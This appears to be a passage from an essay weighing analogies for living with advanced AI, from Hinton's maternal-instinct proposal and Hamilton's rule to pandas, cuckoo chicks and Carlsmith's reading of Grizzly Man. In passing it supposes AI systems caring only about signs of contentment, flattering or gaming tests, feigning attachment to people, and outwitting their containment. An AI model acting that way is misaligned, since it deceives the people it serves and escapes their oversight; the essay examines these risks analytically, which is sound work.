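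Plenty of bosses control employees who are cleverer than they are, so Hinton's example of a baby controlling its mother isn't the only case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. But bosses rely on pay and contracts, which work only while the employee needs the job or fears the law. Hinton's example has the advantage that the mother wants to respond to her baby.

He also answers the worry that an AI could rewrite itself. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that a mother kept awake by a crying baby may want to sleep, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows that the baby would suffer. The cube-maker refused to become a mind that pursues happiness by the same reasoning. It's a good argument, but an AI that cared about something slightly different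 from our welfare would hold on to that for the same reason.

Dupré objects that maternal instinct, as Hinton pictures it, may not exist. Many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately, and much of the attachment develops through experience and under social pressure. Hinton did mention social pressure, and the objection may help his argument a little, since care that a parent can learn is perhaps easier to train into an AI than an instinct that only a mammal's body can produce.

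It is harder to explain where an AI's care would come from. Biologists explain parental care partly by Hamilton's rule, according to which genes for helping a relative spread when:

r × b > c

Here b is the number of extra offspring the relative has, c is the number the helper gives up, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child r is ½, so care that leaves her with one fewer other offspring can spread if it gives the child more than two extra offspring. Humans and AI share no genes, so r is zero and nothing in biology would lead an AI to care for us.

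Developers can try to reward care directly rather than wait for it to evolve. Lo and Zhao find a condition like Hamilton's rule for AI lineages, in which the accuracy of people's rewards takes the place of relatedness. If people could reliably recognise care and reward nothing else, they might get it without kinship. But developers can reward only the signs of care, and rewarding signs already causes problems with flattery and test scores.

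Birds show how badly care can go wrong when it depends on outward signs. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own eggs out of the nest and grown several times her size, partly because the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The example is encouraging in one way, because it shows that an animal can devote itself to an unrelated creature. But the warbler cares for whatever makes the right noise. An AI trained on people who sound contented might similarly end up caring about whether people sound contented rather than whether they are.

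Success would also have drawbacks. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it goes and when it sleeps. Most children eventually stop needing a parent's permission, but it's unclear whether we would ever stop needing the AI's. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that one of Hinton's slides described an AI that wants humans to be happy and to realise "their full but rather limited potential". Hinton called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

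### Would an AI preserve us as we preserve pandas?

People with no maternal feeling for pandas still spend a lot of money keeping them alive. Some hope that AI will look after us in the same spirit, because we are part of the world it came from.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page from If Anyone Builds It. They mainly answer that an AI won't have the human wish to preserve nature. They add that the wish would be no guarantee even if it did, because our concern for nature depends on our other tastes. We protect pandas, but hardly anyone noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out. Many people would gladly get rid of malaria-carrying mosquitoes. Given the technology, we might alter the flies whose larvae eat living animals, perhaps by having them inject an anaesthetic. An AI that preserved humans might likewise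 remove something it found distasteful, such as loneliness or music.

If AI systems get their wants largely from human writing, as Marks and colleagues think, they may well want to preserve living things, and they would probably also rank people above pandas, as humans tend to do. Yudkowsky and Soares's first answer would then be wrong. Their second would still have some force, because people who value human beings have often wanted to improve them against their will.

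A different hope relies on the AI's interests instead of its tastes. In *Good News for Earth*, the journalist Andrew Revkin suggests that an AI needs energy and information, and that a living planet will always hold more information than a dead one. The AI might therefore preserve the biosphere, including humans. Revkin calls this a hypothesis and admits that a negotiated relationship with AI is far from certain. When he put the idea to Google's Gemini, it called the economic argument "compelling", but this is weak support because Gemini was trained to be agreeable.

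Information is worth only as much as it improves later choices, so an AI would have a reason to keep a forest as long as what it was still learning there was worth more than using the land. This reasoning might not protect humans either, since we are the main reason the planet is losing species. Being interesting can even put a species in danger. By the 1840s the great auk, a large flightless seabird, was so rare that collectors would pay well for a specimen, and in 1844 hunters killed the last known breeding pair for a collector.

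### Living beside a mind we can't read

In most of these relationships, humans understood the other species better than it understood them. A shepherd knows what will frighten a sheep, while the sheep has little idea what the shepherd is planning. Loewith's *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* (2025) proposes that how well two parties predict each other helps determine the kind of relationship they have, who holds power in it and how stable it is. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people want and fear, but people still struggle to say what a language model wants. If Loewith is right, this imbalance matters whatever the AI's goals turn out to be.

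Joseph proposes bargaining with independent AI agents. He compares living with them to domesticating animals, but warns that we picture animals doing harm in single violent acts, while agents might do it as swarms in which each one is fairly harmless. He suggests giving agents a legal status like that of a company, with rights in exchange for obligations, and asks which rights we would be willing to offer and they would find beneficial enough to accept. Answering this would require knowing something about what the agents want, though less than we'd need to know to trust them without a bargain. We would learn more from their behaviour once they had the rights.

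In 2024 Carlsmith wrote about two documentaries in which a man tries to befriend a wild animal. In one of them, *My Octopus Teacher*, Craig Foster dives in a kelp forest every day until an octopus touches his hand. Carlsmith admires Foster's gentleness and wishes people approached AI with more of it. He thinks the words "tool" and "competitor" leave out much of what it means to invent a new kind of creature. He also thinks we are too quick to say an AI is "just" a machine or statistics when we don't know what it is.

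The other film, *Grizzly Man*, is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska. He loved them and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site thought Treadwell had acted as if he were with people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the reverse problem with AI systems, because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to appear more attached to us than they are.

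Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Treadwell was wrong to care. Bears are fellow creatures, and some AI systems may be too, even ones that would kill us. Werner Herzog, who directed the film, saw only a "half-bored interest in food" in the bears' faces. Carlsmith thinks this would be too simple a picture of AI, which will understand us very well and may be funny and gracious when it needs to be. He wants people to sympathize with a fellow creature even if they fear it, and still guard against it. Treadwell could have done both by putting up a fence, which would have kept him safer without harming the bears. He didn't need to know what a bear thinks to do that. It is much harder to contain an AI that can work out how its fence was designed.
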